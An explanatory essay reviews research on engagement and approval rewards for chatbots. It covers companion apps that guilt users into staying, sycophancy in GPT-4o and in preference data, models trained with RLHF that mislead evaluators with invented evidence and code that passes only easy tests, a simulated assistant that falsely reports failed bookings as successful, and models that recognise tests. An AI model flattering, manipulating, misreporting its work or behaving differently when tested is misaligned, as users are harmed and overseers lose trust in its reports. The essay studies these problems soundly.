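People sometimes keep talking to a chatbot because its replies discourage them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain from longer use. The share of conversations that contained a farewell ranged from 11% to 23% across three sets, and was higher in longer conversations.

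For their audit, the team had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the companion's last reply and judged it manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

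The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions implied that leaving would hurt them, hinted at something they still had to say, or role-played holding the user back.

We can't tell from the audit what caused this behaviour. Training on engagement could produce it, but so could a developer's instructions or the many clingy lovers in fiction. On some apps the team chose popular characters at random, and users may have written some of those characters to be possessive.

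The experiments are better evidence of the effects of such replies. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six scripted replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further words | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
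| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Says there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics increased engagement on every measure. Participants then rated how they had felt when they read the reply, and the team estimated how much of each tactic's effect each feeling accounted for. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time. Curiosity explained much of the response to the "one more thing" reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases.

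A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the "one more thing" reply again. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at around 57. It worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

The results for anger are less certain than those for curiosity. The team could randomly assign replies but not feelings, and participants gave their ratings after the chat ended. Some may have become angrier because they stayed to argue.

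Even so, this is the closest chatbot parallel to a paper cited to refute it. A participant who wrote "Are you threatening me?" was objecting to the chatbot, but the objection raised its message count. A reward model trained on Chai's continuation signal would learn from that exchange to score the threat as engaging.

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message. Only 15% contained a hostile reaction, although the figure was 33% when Jessie had grabbed the user's arm. About 31% contained curiosity and 43% a polite reply, often from people who seemed not to want to hurt the chatbot's feelings. In three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Most of these participants neither endorsed nor attacked the chatbot, much as many authors cite a paper out of habit.

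In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the pretended grab and 70 after the plea not to go. It was 43 after the "one more thing" reply, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye.

A reward for messages in the current conversation would therefore favour a reply that describes grabbing the user's arm over a polite goodbye. A reward for users returning next month would probably discourage that reply, if people act on what they told the researchers. Neither reward would discourage the "one more thing" reply, which drew the most messages and little resentment.

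### Why a private chat differs from a public feed

A social media post that infuriates one reader can still reach thousands of others, so its author loses very little by driving that reader away. An angry comment from that reader may even bring in some of the others, as opposing comments did in Donati and Song's experiment.

In a private chat, no one else is there to engage if the user takes offence. Suppose a pleasant chatbot's user returns after each visit with probability 0.8, and a provocative chatbot's user with probability 0.5. The expected number of visits is 1/(1 − r), where r is the probability of returning, so the pleasant chatbot gets five visits on average and the provocative one gets two. The provocative chatbot therefore needs two and a half times as many messages per visit to reach the same total.

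If the reward covers only the next message, a provocative answer that reliably gets a retort will score well. The same answer may score badly over a month, because the reward then also reflects any later visits it loses, and flattery may be a better strategy.

Users' accounts suggest that chatbots usually flatter them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, several participants described theirs as a "yes-man". One said, "I kind of wish my chatbot would fight with me a little bit more." *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that people who feel validated are more likely to keep using a chatbot.

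Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users write about ChatGPT. Some users noticed the flattery and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many also believed that OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose to keep people using it. That is evidence of distrust, but users can't know how the company trains its models.

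The argument that provocation loses users also depends on the chatbot treating everyone alike. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. These models were rewarded for approval rather than engagement. But a model rewarded for the number of messages users send might likewise learn to pick quarrels only with people who enjoy them or can't resist answering, in which case the average user would see nothing wrong.

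### Moloch's Bargain

Many people use language models to write for an audience, where the incentives are closer to those of a social media feed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety.

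Each task started from a real text: a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people, each of whom gave their thoughts and chose one version. The simpler method trained the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict each simulated person's thoughts. The researchers instructed the model throughout to stay faithful to its source.

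El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new texts per task and used GPT-4o to look for several kinds of bad content. These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model:

| Task | Model | Win rate | Content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
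| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
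| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The best-known result is that when the Qwen model was trained on social media engagement, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time. About 49 of its 1,024 posts contained disinformation, compared with about 17 before training. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell by 29%.

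"Disinformation" here means only that a post contained numbers that were not in the source, as judged by GPT-4o. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave 80. This check would also flag a correct figure that was not in the source, and it would miss a false statement without numbers.

The other headline figures in El and Zou's abstract pair results from different trained models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the simpler training method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. The underlying results mostly point in the same direction.

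The election results are the most relevant to provocation. Before training, a statement for one candidate called him a "defender of our Constitution". After training, it included an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The training reward made the language more hostile towards the candidate's opponents, but not towards the voters who were choosing. The result resembles the posts about the opposing party that spread on social media because the author's own side enjoys them.

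The results may depend heavily on the simulated audience, as some of its 20 members were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou so repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. Populist language rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. But added figures in election statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement on social media fell slightly. On social media, added figures rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three combinations of model and method. The rise in inflammatory political language is therefore more robust than the rise in disinformation, which gets most of the attention.

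El and Zou also tested sales pitches from their trained Llama model on 38 real people, who preferred them in 56.2% of 925 choices, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which pitch real ones prefer. They ran no such test for elections or social media, where, as they point out, real readers may know the facts and punish a model for making things up.

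For social media, El and Zou asked each simulated reader which of two posts they would "like". The researchers call this engagement, but it is an approval signal by the definitions used here because the reader chooses between two answers. A reader who hated a post could only vote for the other one. The experiment shows that a reward for pleasing people can encourage falsehood and attacks on opponents, but it can't show whether a model learns to enrage its own readers. To test that, the researchers would have to let readers argue with posts they disliked and count those arguments in the reward.

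*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that on a social network of AI agents, accounts with toxic posts received somewhat more engagement overall than accounts without them. But 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their other posts, so toxicity itself doesn't seem to have helped them. The remaining 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts. A lightly trained model might learn from the majority to be civil, while a heavily trained one could learn whatever worked for the minority, as in the earlier example of the rare provocation that scores 115. The readers were also AI agents, and people may react differently.

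### Grok's instructions to be engaging

A developer can also make a chatbot more provocative without any training, by telling it to be engaging. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public threads on X, where bystanders see its answers, unlike in a private chat. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports that millions of people use it there each week.

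In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X and linked Jewish surnames with spreading hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). xAI apologised and blamed a software update, which it said had accidentally brought back some old instructions for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

xAI's engineers ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three that the company identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

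xAI, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances "in order to make the response engaging to the user". The company also said the instruction about tone made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including unsavoury ones.

By this account, no reward for engagement was involved. The instructions were in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before the user's message. A system prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. This explanation suits xAI because a prompt is much easier to fix than a model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive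 things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and source material probably contributed too. Czopek also points to a separate instruction, added the same month, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

It is also hard to say how much the word "engaging" mattered, since another line practically encouraged Grok to offend people. The line about tone may have mattered most. If a user posts something hateful and Grok answers in kind, its answer is sycophantic towards that user and provocative to nearly everyone else who reads the thread, which can't happen in a private chat.

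The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*, citing The New York Times, says that Musk tried to make Grok "edgier" to drive growth on X, and that the plan backfired when the chatbot began producing racist and antisemitic answers. Several senior researchers left as a result. The case is good evidence of what a developer may do in pursuit of engagement, but little evidence of what a model would learn from an engagement reward.

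### What developers say they optimise

Companies that recommend existing content say openly that they train for long-term use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that the image-sharing site Pinterest now uses in several parts of its service. The rewards credit an item for deeper engagement later in the session and for drawing people into new interests, and they also account for negative engagement. In live tests, they improved engagement and measures related to retention.

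*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) goes further by using a language model to simulate the user. From a person's history, the simulator predicts how they would react to an item, including whether they would like it and what comment they would write. A designer can check whether the predicted comment is hostile, which a predicted number of comments would not reveal. Both systems choose among existing items, so they can promote provocative content but can't create it. However, a developer could apply either kind of reward to a chatbot's answers.

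OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable.

The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is an engagement signal by the definition used here, but a better one than the number of messages, since someone who came only to argue probably won't come back every day for a month. But people may also return because the chatbot flatters them or because they are lonely, and a count of visits doesn't show the reason.

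OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* celebrates record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes advertising as a source of income. Advertising gives the company a financial reason to keep people coming back. The post doesn't say that OpenAI trains models to increase return visits, and a company can track a number without using it as a reward. But managers who compare two versions of a model and release the one with better retention are selecting for engagement, even if no training run used it as a reward.

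## Language models trained on approval

Developers have mostly trained chatbots on approval, which lets an insulted user give the answer a low rating. This probably helps explain why chatbots are known for flattery rather than for provoking arguments.

Existing votes fit this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better reply. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it.

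| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more with the user | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

None of the three showed raters favouring answers that challenged the user. Many challenges are polite, but an answer written to annoy the user would usually contain one, so training a model on these votes gives it little reward for provocation. It modestly rewards agreement, which is a problem when the user is wrong.

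### What a rater can check

A rater who knows nothing about the subject can still penalise an answer that is rude, contradicts itself or ignores half the question, but has to look up a statistic to find out that it was invented. Users are often in a worse position than paid raters, since someone who asked a question because they didn't know the answer is unlikely to notice that the reply is wrong.

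A confident wrong answer can beat a correct one that admits some doubt, even if every rater who notices the error picks the correct answer. Suppose raters who miss the error pick the confident answer 70% of the time. If 40% of raters notice the error, the wrong answer gets 42% of the votes (0.6 × 0.7). If only 20% notice, it gets 56%. The wrong answer wins a majority whenever fewer than about 29% of raters notice the error.

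The wrong answer in this example doesn't flatter anyone, and every rater is trying to pick the better reply. Collecting more votes would only measure the 56% more precisely. Giving raters more time, or hiring raters who know the subject, would help because more of them would notice the error.

Training can also spread the damage from hard questions to easy ones. A reward model learns from votes on both, so it may associate a certain tone with winning votes and score that tone highly on every question.

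### Agreement in the preference data

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chatbots of the time and found them sycophantic. They praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user suggested an incorrect answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

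The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer the worker had picked. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthful answers were also more likely to be picked, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points.

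A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the team generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They compared it with a bare correction and with one that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

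Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction also usually picked the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the false belief themselves, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and couldn't tell which answer was right, as in the arithmetic above.

When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 ordinary answers, the chatbot became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the chatbot became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to slant feedback to suit the user. Voters had favoured both truth and agreement, and the net effect depended on the task and the training method.

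Agreeing with a user is good service when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the claims in their three datasets by whether they were valid. Each figure below is a margin, calculated as how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
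| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right, as a designer would want. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most for invalid claims about morals or relationships. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap also widened from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena, while it narrowed from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

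Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because each group understood its task differently. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply pick the reply they like, whereas an annotator on a project about human values may judge more carefully. If so, a developer can reduce sycophancy and still use votes by changing who votes and what they are asked to judge.

### Training that persuades raters

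Preference data shows what raters reward, but not what a model will do to get the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with standard RLHF, then checked both the models and the people who judged them.

For one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading it all would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely on the model's argument. For the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. On both tasks, evaluators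 earned more money for correct judgements.

The team trained the reading model with two rewards. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The team had too little human data on programs, so for the programming reward it imitated human checking. Students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

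| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. The figures for accepted outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't explain them.

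The outputs had become harder to judge. The evaluators had not become lazier, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model had invented evidence before training too, sometimes nonsensically, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing. In one case an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was tidier and passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator had identified it as wrong.

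Wen's team also trained models using correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The models had only about seven billion parameters, and today's models would get many more of these questions right, leaving fewer errors to disguise. But people now give models much longer tasks, which are harder to check in ten minutes. The reward in the programming experiment was an automatic test rather than human approval, so that result is better evidence of what happens when any check is easier to pass than the real task. The reading results did come from rewards based on human judgement, and there the model gained approval by making its wrong answers more persuasive.

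### Feedback from users who can be gamed

A model rarely knows anything about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves. In the simulations by Williams and Carroll, the model could pick out the small fraction of manipulable users by their background descriptions, which contained hints that, for instance, they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

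The behaviour the models learned depended on what users could see. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad feedback when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. Neither behaviour would annoy users when they gave feedback, though the false booking report would annoy them once they discovered it.

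The team used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. But ordinary tests could easily miss the problem. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

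### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used a reward of this kind to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

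OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. These included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

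OpenAI already used many rewards, for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked them. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be useful at a low weight but make a model more flattering at a slightly higher one. In an invented example, the older rewards give an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs reward gives them 4 and 7. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 5.6 to 5.4. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by the same margin, and training will make it more common.

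Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions. A small group of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to different versions, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because of the users' approval.

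The same kind of signal failed twice, first as a reward in training and then as a test of the result. Counting thumbs-ups is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to seek them. The A/B test also tracked "usage patterns", an engagement signal that flattery may raise as well. Neither account includes figures for the results, so we can't tell how much usage affected the decision.

OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and it can't establish how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company promised to block future releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

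### Voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by its visitors' votes. As Wen and colleagues point out, companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, so they have reason to compete for a high rank. The voters are anonymous, and many spend about a minute on a comparison.

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to suit human preferences. The gap between the two versions suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to win votes. It doesn't show that the tuned version was less accurate, since readers also value a friendlier manner.

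The site's operators also publish rankings that correct for style, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. It estimates a score for each model and how many votes an answer gains from its length and from formatting such as headings and lists, then removes that advantage. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival whose answers are half as long. If doubling the length of an answer normally earns 57% of the votes by itself, the corrected figure is about 53%. When the operators introduced the correction in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

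This corrects for padding, although it may overcorrect where a longer answer really is better. It has no term for agreeing with the user, which is where the votes on Chatbot Arena looked worst in Bhattacharjee's data. A developer could add one, but it would have to apply only when the user was wrong, and someone would have to judge that first, whereas a computer can measure length by counting words.

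### Whether approval is the cause

The case against rewarding approval has weakened since 2023. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage in the training of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Developers normally train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions by imitating good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on people's preferences.

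The team used three tests. In one, they disputed the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and recorded how often it gave in. In another, users described their background and beliefs before asking for the model's opinion. The last used requests for personal advice, including posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

In all nine comparisons, covering three models on three tests, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. SmolLM3's sycophancy on the advice test rose from 41% to 77% during supervised fine-tuning and then fell to 74%.

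This is strong evidence that removing approval from training wouldn't remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence about where sycophancy comes from. Developers often take the answers used in supervised fine-tuning from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and people's approval may have shaped those models. A new model can then learn to agree with users from those answers, even if it is never trained on approval directly. The open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, which is a gentler process than repeatedly generating new answers and rewarding the ones live users like. GPT-4o changed noticeably after an update in which OpenAI altered its rewards, so the later stages of training can matter a great deal.

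Other parts of the defence hold up reasonably well. Raters do penalise the errors they notice, as the advantage for truthful answers in HH-RLHF shows. Developers also now combine approval with written principles and with rewards checked against known answers, though neither addition guarantees that a model won't learn to agree with users. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by about two points during preference training and by almost twelve in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could verify.

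Written principles can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose instructions stressed these values, and compared it with a model whose judge had instructions that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The effect is modest, given that the team chose values they expected to encourage agreement, and values picked at random pushed the results in both directions. But no human rater was involved, so an instruction to be supportive can have some of the same effect as human raters who like support.

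### Measured sycophancy in 2026

Developers now report on sycophancy in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. In 2025 OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can also err by being too critical.

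These are real improvements on the chatbots of 2023, but no common scale shows how much sycophancy remains. In Yang's results, the finished SmolLM3 scored 43% on the pushback test, 92% on the opinions test and 75% on the advice test. Each score is a fair measure of one behaviour, but a developer who published only one could make the model look fairly robust or almost entirely sycophantic.

Tests may also not reflect the conditions in which people use chatbots. Many assistants now store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. A long stretch of unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the prompt didn't cause the increase. A model that passes a test with an anonymous question may therefore do worse with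 someone who has been using it for months.

Another problem is that the strongest models often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43% of its automated audit conversations the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the system card gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% is a reason to expect a sycophancy score to differ somewhat from how sycophantic the model is with users, but it can't be used to correct the score, because the audits cover many kinds of behaviour.

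### When approval rewards controversy

If a developer pools the votes of raters who disagree, the scores follow the Borda count, which usually favours an answer that most people can accept. Approval can still favour a divisive answer, but only under particular conditions.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are riskier than paid votes because clicking is voluntary. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people a partisan answer to a political question. 300 people love it, and 10% of them click thumbs-up. Another 600 mildly dislike it, but only 2% of them click thumbs-down. The answer gets 30 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, a net score of 18. Now suppose 800 people mildly like a fair-minded answer and 100 mildly dislike it. If 2% of each group click, it gets 16 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, a net score of 14. The partisan answer scores higher, even though twice as many people dislike it as like it.

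The developer can avoid this result by using the share of clicks that are positive, which is 71% for the partisan answer and 89% for the fair-minded one. Angrier opponents would also correct it. If 5% of the people who disliked the partisan answer clicked thumbs-down, its net score would be zero. So enthusiasts can put a divisive answer ahead on net score only while its opponents stay fairly calm, whereas in an unsigned count the opponents' angry clicks would raise its score.

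Rewarding approval probably leads to controversy more often by favouring answers that agree with the user. The user is normally the only person who judges a private answer, so it can be as one-sided as that user likes. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by almost 20 points on contested moral and personal questions, where the other person in the dispute has no vote. The advice test that Yang's team used includes pairs of posts describing the same dispute from opposite sides, and it counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both people. Both would give their own answer a thumbs-up, but would probably be furious to read what the chatbot had told the other person.

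## Reward models trained on citation counts

Two research groups have trained language models to propose research ideas, using a reward based on how many citations such ideas tend to attract. Tenner's objection to citation counts therefore applies directly to these rewards.

### A judge that predicts citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by the total number of citations it is expected to receive, so a citation that refutes the paper counts the same as one that supports it.

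The group started with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside journal publication. They paired papers from the same narrow subject and a similar date, because papers in some fields are cited more than in others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its total. If that paper had 100 citations, for example, the other could have at most 70. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

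They then trained language models to act as judges. A judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The test pairs had wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. To succeed on a pair, a judge had to pick the right paper whichever came first in the prompt. The version with 30 billion parameters succeeded on 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 81.6% with no special training. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

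A title and abstract are enough to predict fairly well which of two papers will have more citations. But the judge has no access to the data, detailed methods or citing papers, so it can't detect mistakes that the abstract doesn't reveal or determine how many of the citations are critical.

### What the judge seems to look for

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on scores from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research in news, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs. The 30-billion-parameter judge picked the paper with the higher score in 86.3% of 599 pairs, up from 78.1% before training. They present this as evidence that the judge's taste carries over to other measures, though they say in their appendix that the Altmetric score measures attention rather than scientific quality.

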